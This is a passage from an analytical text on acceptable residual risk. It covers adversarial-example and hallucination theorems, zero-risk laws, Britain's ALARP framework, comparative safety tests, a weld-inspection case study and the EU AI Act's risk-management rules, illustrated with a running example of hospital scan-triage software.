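Here ε is the largest change the attacker can make, measured as a straight-line distance. U measures how concentrated the images in a class are, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the cube. The theorem assumes that U is finite, that the classifier labels every possible input, and that the label in question covers at most half the cube.

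With U at 1 and ε at 1, the chance is over 99%. In an image with 10,000 pixels, an ε of 1 is a typical change of only 1% of the brightness range per pixel. But U is 1 only when images are spread evenly over the cube, and such images look like television static. Suppose instead that each pixel in a class of scans varied independently over half its range. U would be 2 to the power of 10,000, and the formula would guarantee nothing unless the attacker could change a typical pixel by about 47% of the range, which a radiologist would notice. Neighbouring pixels in real scans also tend to match, which crowds the scans together even more.

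The formula is therefore of little use for assessing faint changes to highly concentrated classes of images, though classifiers of such images may still be vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues compared enlarged pictures of handwritten digits with small colour photographs, which had nearly the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072). The photographs were much easier to attack, even when the classifiers had been trained on attacks. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the photographs being less concentrated. They concluded that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

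Even where the theorem applies, it only establishes that a harmful input exists. The risk depends on how often such an input reaches the software. Random noise from a scanner is unlikely to produce one. An attacker will look for one, but the search may be too difficult to compute. The theorem is therefore more worrying for security than for accidents.

Shafahi and colleagues also describe a way around their result. If the classifier can answer "I don't know", the regions with labels can be small and far apart. An attacker could still alter scans so that the classifier answers "I don't know". The hospital would send those scans to a radiologist, and enough of them would bring back the old queue.

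### Whether language models must give false answers

Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare in a language model but does not remove it, some prompts can still trigger it.

Researchers have reached more precise results about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analysed the base model, which is what developers have after the first stage of training, when a model has learned to imitate a large body of text. They compared producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and derived

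error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate is how often the model's probabilities give the wrong answer when used to tell valid statements from errors in an equal mix of the two. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements to which it gives high probability and how often those statements occur in the training text.

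Birthdays make a good example because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text contained no birthdays, the model could judge them no better than a coin toss, so its misjudgement rate would be one half. With δ at zero, the error rate is then at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, as expected from picking dates at random.

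Kalai and colleagues also derived a minimum error rate for models that have seen some of the facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation uses a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

These results require a well-calibrated base model and, in the birthday case, facts without a pattern. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala also depends on an unusual meaning of "fact". *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact there is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it stated something true that Wikipedia left out. A proof that hallucination in this sense is inevitable doesn't show that a model must make false statements.

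Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never gives a false answer. Their own inequality implies that the system must be badly calibrated, but developers can give up calibration in later training.

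Eliminating risk this way makes the system less useful, because it cannot answer questions outside its database. Similarly, hospital software that abstained on every scan would never misrank one, but radiologists would be back to reading scans in order of arrival.

Most developers want something in between, and Kalai and colleagues suggest a scoring rule for it. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With *t* at 90%, the loss is 9 points. A model with confidence *c* can expect to score

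c − 9 × (1 − c)

by answering, which is positive only if *c* is above 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated model that followed this rule would be wrong on nearly one in ten of the answers it was least sure of. Raising *t* towards 100% removes more errors, but also more of the right answers.

Ordinary tests reward models for guessing rather than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, made the same complaint when it launched a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers.

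Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model did not get right and defines its "hallucination rate" as the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is only 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It therefore guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini's much lower rate shows that frequent guessing is not a mathematical necessity.

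But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Someone who can check the answers may prefer Claude Fable 5.2 to a model that abstains more and knows less, but a pharmacist looking up a dose in a hurry probably shouldn't prefer it.

### When Congress required zero

In 1958, Congress tried to require zero cancer risk from food additives. The Delaney Clause provides that no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Its sponsor, Representative James Delaney, was reacting to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a cancer-causing pesticide, in food. He wanted that door "slammed shut and locked", according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (9th Cir. 1992).

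The rule was strict for a good reason. When Congress extended it to colourings in 1960, the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody could say how to establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. He said people were already unavoidably exposed to some of these substances, so it made sense not to add more on purpose. The public also loses very little when a colouring is banned.

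In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics that people apply to the skin, hair or nails, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated a person's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk".

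Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed that the risks were trivial. It cited an estimate that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk of cancer if the peanut contains the permitted amount of a natural poison. But the judges concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had left no exception for trivial risks.

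They also explained how the rule could make people less safe. A manufacturer that can't use a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one that is poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in ten million. Because Congress required zero risk only for cancer, the switch would be legal even though it doubled the risk.

The same thing could happen with pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt four of them whose cancer risk it considered negligible. According to the congressional auditors at GAO, this generally meant that a pesticide added no more than a one-in-a-million risk of cancer over a lifetime. The Ninth Circuit rejected the exemption in 1992 and said any change was up to Congress. After the Supreme Court let that decision stand, EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk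 Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, a former head of the agency, had warned that more harmful pesticides could replace some of them.

In 1996, Congress replaced the zero-risk standard for pesticide residues with "a reasonable certainty of no harm" and applied the new standard to both raw and processed food. Regulators could allow slightly higher residues if using the pesticide spared consumers a greater health risk. But the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* stresses that Congress did not repeal the Delaney Clause, which still covers other additives.

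In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye in sweets and cakes. The FDA's *FD&C Red No. 3* explains that high doses caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism in those animals, and that there is no evidence the dye causes cancer in humans. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the agency had found that the dye met the standard of reasonable certainty of no harm, but had to ban it anyway.

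One advantage of the clause is that officials can't give in to a company that presses them to judge a risk leniently, because they may not weigh the risk at all. That protection may justify an occasional pointless ban on a food dye. A pointless ban would do much more harm if it applied to software that replaces a more dangerous way of working. If a law banned any program that had ever misranked an urgent scan, the hospital would have to keep its old queue.

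### Zero as a goal

Sweden, by contrast, made zero a goal while still allowing cars on the road. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, which aims for nobody to be killed or seriously injured on the country's roads. The policy gave the people who design and run the roads much of the responsibility for ensuring that ordinary mistakes aren't fatal. For example, engineers put cable barriers between opposing lanes so that a driver who drifts across the road hits a cable instead of oncoming traffic.

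Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997 and 229 in 2023. It badly missed an early target of halving deaths by 2007, when 471 people died. Deaths also fell in other rich countries, so the goal can't account for the whole decline.

Critics considered the goal of zero road deaths irrational because it seemed to ignore costs. In *Can Injury Prevention Efforts Go Too Far?* (1999), the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued that pursuing it could become so expensive that more people would die overall, because less money would be left to prevent other deaths.

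The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has defended such goals. In *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005), Edvardsson and Hansson argued that a goal is meant to guide and motivate action. It should therefore be precise, measurable, possible to approach, and motivating. A goal can meet these criteria even if no one ever fully reaches it. In *Vision Zero: Is It Irrational?* (2007), Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson applied the criteria to Sweden's Vision Zero policy and rejected the charge that it was irrational.

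Hansson's defence of a zero goal is convincing if officials can still compare costs as they work towards it. Elvik's warning applies if they treat every step towards zero as worth any price. A government can keep zero as its long-term aim and still choose a barrier that saves ten lives over one that saves two for the same money.

The hospital could adopt the goal that no urgent scan ever waits more than 30 minutes. Staff can count the failures each month, investigate every one, and get closer to zero without knowing whether they will reach it. "Completely safe AI" is a much worse goal, because nobody could say how far away it was. But even with the better goal, the hospital still has to decide whether to switch the software on this year, when it expects one patient to be injured.

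## When a remaining risk is low enough to accept

For decisions like the hospital's, British safety regulators estimate a person's yearly risk of dying from an activity and place it in one of three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the people responsible must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
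| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and keep it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the existing precautions in place |

The scheme comes from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In HSE's terms, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing it, and they accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

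### Where the figures come from

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public could debate them. To set its limits, HSE looked at the risks people in Britain already faced.

A risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. HSE thought the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower line of 1 in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't worry people or change how they behave.

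These comparisons show what risks people put up with, which isn't the same as what they should put up with. A miner may have taken a dangerous job because there was no other work nearby. The comparisons also go out of date. More than 5,000 people a year died on British roads when HSE wrote the document, but about 1,600 do now, so the limit for the public is about four times today's average risk on the roads. HSE has nevertheless kept its figures. It extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), and HSE (2025) announced a review of its guidelines for inspectors but ruled out changing the scheme's principles.

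Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the average risk to workers at a plant to 1 in 5,000. HSE rejected this figure for a reason that matters for AI. It replied that an average depends on whom the operator counts. A plant could meet the limit by including its office staff, without making the reactor hall any safer.

### Why the limits need judgement

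The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers often misuse these limits. The limits aren't set by law, and they apply to the combined risk from all the hazards a person faces. If a company allowed the risk from each of 20 hazards to reach 1 in 10,000 for the same neighbour, the neighbour's total risk would be about 1 in 500.

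Another common mistake is to make the limit ten times stricter when a hazard threatens ten people. The limit applies to one person's risk, which doesn't depend on how many others are in danger. Engineers have to assess separately how likely an accident is to kill many people at once.

HSE warns its inspectors in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A risk calculated as 1 in 200,000 could actually be 1 in 20,000.

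The hospital software shows how the limits can mislead when a risk is averaged over people who don't face it. If one in ten of the patients it injures dies, its one injury a year amounts to 0.1 deaths a year. Spread over the 20,000 patients who have a scan, the risk is 1 in 200,000, well inside the tolerable band. But a delayed scan can kill only the 200 patients with urgent conditions, and their risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit for the public.

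HSE tells its inspectors to consider the person most exposed to a hazard, so the second figure applies. By that figure, the software looks unacceptable. But the old queue injured three patients a year, which would put the risk to urgent patients at about 1 in 670. A hospital that followed the limit literally would have to reject the old queue as well as the software and stop scanning people, and far more of them would die.

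The limit fits poorly here because HSE designed it for industrial plants, which add risk to the lives of workers and neighbours. Patients with a brain bleed are already in great danger, and the software reduces it. HSE said that it did not apply exactly the same limits to every risk. The middle band's requirement to keep reducing the risk is more useful to the hospital than the limit on either side of it.

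### Gross disproportion

The courts had defined "reasonably practicable" long before HSE drew its bands. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway gave way, the Court of Appeal considered whether the employer should have made the roadway secure. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost matters less as the risk gets greater.

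HSE turns this into a ratio:

disproportion = cost of the measure / (deaths prevented × value of preventing one death)

The value of preventing a death is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. *CBA to demonstrate ALARP* (Goodfellow, 2025) gives the official British figure as £1,336,800 in 2003, or about £2 million after inflation.

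Suppose the hospital could pay technicians £300,000 a year to look at every scan that has waited half an hour, and that this would halve the deaths from misranking, preventing 0.05 deaths a year. That benefit is valued at £100,000 a year, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 3. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the hospital would reject the idea.

Under British guidance it probably couldn't. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says that a measure can be judged not worth doing only if its ratio of costs to benefits exceeds a "disproportion factor", which rises with the risk. For major industrial hazards, HSE uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable line, and at least 10 at the upper limit. A ratio of 3 might be grossly disproportionate for a risk of 1 in 500,000, but it isn't for patients whose risk is 1 in 2,000. The case for the technicians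 would be stronger if the calculation included patients who are injured but survive.

HSE adds some rules about what may go on the scales:

- A company can't plead poverty, because the size of the business doesn't change what is reasonably practicable.
- Any money that a measure saves counts against its cost.
- If the measure moves the same hazard onto other people, their added risk reduces its benefit. Pumping fumes out of a workshop and into the street is HSE's example.
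- If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the lowest risk. It can't choose a less protective option because it is much cheaper.

The last rule matters for AI because companies often want to replace people with software to save money. Under ALARP, that saving can justify some extra risk only if the cost of keeping the people would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it avoids.

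Inspectors rarely need to do the calculation. HSE expects most companies to follow relevant good practice, meaning methods it already accepts as reducing a particular risk far enough. It also warns that a practice isn't necessarily good just because a whole industry follows it. Developers of new kinds of AI have fewer established practices to rely on, so they will more often have to do the calculation themselves.

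The word "gross" is now in dispute. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a Supreme Court judge called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* reports that a 2025 review of nuclear regulation proposed requiring only what is proportionate to the risk. In March 2026, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. It argued that the industry had become too cautious, with a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from a site when the average person receives 2.6 a year from all sources. It also asked a panel of experts to clarify the three bands for nuclear sites. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the clarified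 definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by late September.

HSE defends the bias towards safety partly because estimates of risk are imprecise, and a mistake does more harm when the risk is high. Critics can answer that £20 million spent on preventing one death might have prevented ten elsewhere at £2 million each. The strength of that objection depends on where the money would otherwise go. A public hospital might spend it on nurses, but a weaker test would save nobody if a software company paid the money to shareholders, as it might.

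### Four other tests

ALARP asks what more somebody could do. Several other tests compare a new system with a fixed reference point.

| Test | Origin | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB, French for "globally at least as good" | French railways | Risk of the new system ≤ risk of the equivalent existing system |
| MEM, minimum endogenous mortality | German engineering, later a European railway standard | Added risk of death ≤ 5% of the lowest death rate of any age group |
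| Positive risk balance | German ethics commission on automated driving, 2017 | Total harm with automation < total harm with human drivers |
| Careful and competent driver | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety of automated vehicles ≥ safety of careful and competent human drivers |

GAMAB is easy to apply if the existing system has good records. But if the existing system is bad, a new one can pass while being nearly as bad. Software that injured 2.9 patients a year would be better than the hospital's old queue, even if an afternoon's work could bring the figure down to one. And if an AI agent does something no earlier system did, there is nothing to compare it with.

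MEM avoids that problem by using a reference that has nothing to do with the technology. Children between five and fifteen have the lowest death rate, which the railway standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. The limit for a new system is therefore

0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

The 5% allows for one person to be exposed to about 20 such systems. Children in rich countries now die at a rate closer to 1 in 10,000, so an engineer who updated the reference rate would have to halve the limit, even if the machines were no more dangerous than before.

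The more serious problem with MEM is that it ignores benefits. A device with no benefit that just met the limit would be acceptable, even if 60 million people used it and it killed 600 of them a year. The hospital's software poses a risk of 1 in 2,000 to urgent patients, so it would exceed the limit by a factor of 50, even though it prevents two deaths for every one it causes.

Positive risk balance accounts for the benefits of automation by comparing total harm with and without it. The German commission meant it as a minimum requirement. It thought regulators could justify licensing automated vehicles only if the vehicles were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, but it also wanted the remaining harm reduced further. A company that presents a positive balance as proof that its cars are safe enough is treating this minimum as sufficient.

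The human average is also an easy target, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or showing off. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause half the crashes. Everybody else then has a crash rate of

0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times the average

A driverless car that crashed 30% less often than the average driver would easily pass the German test of positive risk balance, but it would still crash about 26% more often than sober, attentive drivers. Published crash data for driverless cars mostly use a benchmark that includes all drivers, so they are more useful for judging positive risk balance than for judging whether a car meets the British standard.

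The Act requires British ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would otherwise be. The two aims can conflict. The car in the example is less safe than a careful driver, but it would still prevent a lot of crashes if it replaced mostly drunk drivers, though it would cause crashes if it replaced mostly careful ones.

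The standard of a careful and competent driver is hard to apply because nobody publishes a crash rate for such drivers, so someone has to decide who qualifies. It also works badly where a machine could do much better than any person. A careful driver can't see a pedestrian through thick fog, but radar might. If a manufacturer left the radar out to save £100 a car, its cars could match the careful driver and still hit people they might have avoided. An engineer applying ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) would consider whether the radar would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost.

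### A better average with a new victim

Any test that uses totals can miss an increase in risk to one group. In the earlier case, for example, the software misranks 10% of the urgent scans from the new scanner and none of the others. Ward doctors still catch half of its errors in time, and the old queue was equally risky for everyone.

| | Urgent scans a year | Injuries with the old queue | Injuries with the software |
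|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanners | 160 | 2.4 | 0 |
| New scanner | 40 | 0.6 | 2 |
| All patients | 200 | 3 | 2 |

Injuries fall by a third, so the software passes both GAMAB and positive risk balance. But an urgent patient in the new scanner has a 5% chance of injury, up from 1.5%. That increase may or may not be fair if it were unavoidable, but the hospital can avoid it. If radiologists read the new scanner's images in order of arrival, as before, and use the software for the rest, the expected number of injuries falls to 0.6.

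The extra injuries are therefore new and avoidable, but the total doesn't show them. HSE partly addresses this by asking companies to assess risks across the whole system and then location by location, since a measure that costs too much everywhere may be reasonable where the risk is high or the measure is cheap. A provider that already checks each scanner separately could do the same for each group of patients. It would still have to choose the right groups, because a table that divided these patients by age would probably not reveal the extra injuries.

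### A worked case: inspecting welds

Engineers at the Alan Turing Institute, HSE and several universities have tried to apply ALARP to an AI model. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) studied software that looks for three kinds of defect in X-ray images of welds: cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach all the way through the joint.

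The test used 246 radiographs. The model misclassified 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous welds as sound. It correctly identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration and raised false alarms on 5 of the 77 sound welds.

They then compared three strategies. In the manual one, an inspector examines every radiograph for £350 and never makes a mistake. In the automated one, the company repairs whatever the model reports. In the hybrid, an inspector checks a weld only if the model reports cracking or lack of penetration, the two more serious defects. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. A failure costs far more, and the amount depends on which defect remains in the weld.

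| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are expected costs per radiograph, including repairs and failures. The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect. Since nobody knows beforehand which welds are defective, the choice depends on how many there are. The hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld and loses an average of £1,666 on each defective one, if the three defects are equally common. It breaks even when

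share of sound welds = 1,666 / (1,666 + 306) = 84.5%

The porosity costs are about £250 higher than the printed test results imply, but correcting them would lower the break-even share only to about 84%.

### How an error that never happened decides the result

The row for lack of penetration is odd because the model found all 60 of these defects, yet automation costs £1,152 more than an inspector. If the model really never made a mistake on them, automation would cost only the £3,000 repair, which is £350 less than the inspector.

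The difference comes from what the researchers assumed before the test. They used a uniform prior, which treats the model's four possible answers as equally likely for each type of weld and gives each answer the weight of one imaginary radiograph. After 60 real successes, the chance that the model calls such a weld sound is

(0 + 1) / (60 + 4) = 1/64

A failure from this defect costs about £97,500 on average. Divided by 64, that adds about £1,520 to the expected cost of each radiograph, which is more than the difference in cost between automation and the inspector.

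It is right to allow for misses that haven't happened yet, since by the rule of three, 60 successes can't rule out a miss rate of 5%. But the figure of 1/64 depends heavily on the prior, and automation would be cheaper if the true chance of a miss were below about 1 in 270. An engineer who knew that lack of penetration shows up as an obvious dark line might reasonably start with a more favourable prior, while one who expected blurred images from a building site might start with a less favourable one. On the researchers' own assumptions, the model would need to identify about 270 such welds in a row before automation became cheaper. Anyone using this method should try several priors and report whether the decision changes.

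The failure costs deserve the same treatment. Di Francesco and colleagues modelled three-quarters of failures as minor, at around £50,000, and the rest as major, averaging £240,000. A death valued at £2 million is far outside that range. If one major failure in ten killed somebody, the average cost of a failure would rise from £97,500 to £147,500, and the hybrid would break even only when about 89% of welds were sound. The method works equally well with other cost models, as the researchers say, but a company that copied their numbers would leave out harm to people, which is what safety law is mainly about.

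### Where the stopping rule falls short

Di Francesco and colleagues also estimated the value of further testing. They calculated that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 radiographs with lack of penetration, so they would stop testing if it cost more than that. More generally, they say that the risk from a model is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) when the cost of further verification exceeds its benefit.

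That rule amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. The researchers would leave out a measure that costs £8,000 and reduces risk by an amount worth £5,000. Its cost is 1.6 times its benefit, and HSE wants companies to adopt measures that cost up to twice their benefit even when the risk is close to broadly acceptable.

The same gap affects the choice between the strategies. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 welds are sound and the rest are split equally among the three defects. Going by the printed test results, the hybrid costs about £117,000 less than manual inspection but leaves about seven defective welds unrepaired. Having an inspector examine every weld would add about £293,000 in inspection and repair costs and avoid about £176,000 in expected failure costs. The added cost is about 1.7 times the benefit, so under HSE's guidance the company should keep its inspectors despite the higher total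 cost.

| Disproportion factor | Share of welds that must be sound before the hybrid is justified |
|---|---|
| 1 (break-even) | 84% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 10 | 98% |

Multiplying the £5,107 by a disproportion factor wouldn't fix the stopping rule, because the figure doesn't measure the value of safety. The study's inspectors never miss a defect, so a company that uses them has no failures left to prevent. Learning more about the model can only help the company decide whether to stop paying the inspectors. Spending money on that may be sensible, but it is a way to find savings, and the law doesn't require it.

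### Inspectors who make mistakes

Di Francesco and colleagues assumed perfect inspectors, which they call unrealistic, to give the model the hardest possible comparison. Small error rates would reverse some results. Automation would be cheaper for lack of penetration if inspectors missed more than about 1.2% of welds with that defect, and for cracking if they missed more than about 3.8%. A company should therefore measure its inspectors' error rate before it decides whether to automate, perhaps by mixing radiographs with known defects into their ordinary work.

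The assumption also makes the hybrid look better than it is, because the hybrid depends on inspectors to confirm the model's warnings. Suppose inspectors miss 5% of cracks, and that their errors are independent of the model's.

| Strategy | Share of cracked welds left unrepaired |
|---|---|
| Automated | 4.4% |
| Manual | 5% |
| Hybrid | 9.1% |

The hybrid misses almost twice as many cracks here as either the inspector or the model alone, although using both sounds like the most cautious strategy. The inspector sees only the welds that the model has flagged, so they can overrule a correct warning but can't find a crack that the model has missed. The hospital would have the same problem if it asked a radiologist to confirm the scans that the software ranked as urgent and nobody looked at the bottom of the queue.

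## Who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of software that ranks hospital scans is the first to decide whether the remaining risk to patients is acceptable. Yet if the software misranks a scan, a patient suffers and the provider may never hear about it. By contrast, if a weld fails because inspection software missed a crack, the company that relied on the software pays for much of the damage.

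The rule is in Article 9 of the Act, which covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and Annex III lists these uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under one of the laws in Annex I.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website, requires a provider to reduce the residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system overall. Both judgments are needed because many small risks can add up to a large one, and a low total can still include a risk that nobody should accept, such as the damaged image files.

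Lawmakers did not specify who judges whether a remaining risk is acceptable. The provider has to run the risk management process, so it judges first, and others can only review its judgement.

### Practices that the Act bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices outright, such as building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A company can't make such a database legal by showing that it rarely misidentifies anyone, because lawmakers objected to the practice itself.

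Some bans do depend on safeguards, however. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such images, whatever safeguards it has. A provider of a general image generator breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

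According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Applying the ban therefore requires someone to judge how much reduction is sufficient, and so how much residual risk is acceptable.

### When Article 9 takes effect

Article 9 is not yet binding. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the AI Act Explorer's page for the article still shows that date, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

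| Kind of system | Article 9 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it belongs to a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's software is probably a medical device, so the later date would normally apply. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a provider that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers a reason to keep an old design even when a new one would be safer.

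The amended Act also allows the European Commission to limit how Article 9 applies to products covered by other safety laws that protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The provider of the hospital's software may therefore have to comply mainly with medical-device law.

### A standard without numbers

Companies usually turn to a technical standard when a law uses a word as vague as "acceptable". The relevant one is *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), which is still a draft, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

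The draft follows Guide 51 in defining acceptable risk as risk that people accept based on society's current values (the definitions are available in the sample of iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*). The provider therefore has to work out what society accepts and turn that into an objective criterion.

Two honest providers could do this differently. One might require 95% confidence that the software misses no more than one urgent scan in 100. By the rule of three, the test on 300 urgent scans, with no misses, is just enough to show this. The other might set the limit at one in 500, which would take 1,500 urgent scans without a miss. Both criteria are objective in that anyone can check whether the software meets them, but the software passes one and fails the other on the same test results.

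CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for comment through their national members on 7 May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date.

Public comments may have little effect on the first edition of prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two bodies could skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the comment stage went well, and then deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, companies could be using the standard before anyone has acted on an objection that a patients' group made in October.

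Once the European Commission formally lists a standard under the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* reports that the first such standard, on quality management, has been published. It gained its legal status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If prEN 18228 is also listed, a provider could gain the presumption for Article 9 by measuring its software against a limit it chose itself.

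Galisai (2026) argues that general standards should govern the process and the evidence, while separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. This is sensible, because no single miss rate could suit both brain scans and job applications. But until experts in medical imaging agree on a profile, each provider will have to choose its own threshold.

### Whether Article 9 amounts to ALARP

Some legal scholars read Article 9 as a version of ALARP, the British rule that lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. On this reading, the practices Article 5 bans correspond to Britain's unacceptable band, high-risk systems to the middle band, and most other AI to the broadly acceptable band.

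The comparison is useful, but Article 9(5) doesn't mention cost. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Suppose adding a second model would cost the provider £1 million a year and prevent 0.005 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £10,000 a year, so the cost is 100 times the benefit. A British inspector would almost certainly let the provider leave the second model out. The literal wording of Article 9(5) would require the provider to add it, because it is technically feasible.

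Article 9 also has no equivalent of the broadly acceptable band, where a British company can generally keep its existing precautions and stop there.

Supporters of the ALARP reading can point to other parts of the article. Measures must be "appropriate and targeted", and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" when implementing them. More importantly, Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that someone can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that spending £1 million to prevent 0.005 deaths isn't reasonable.

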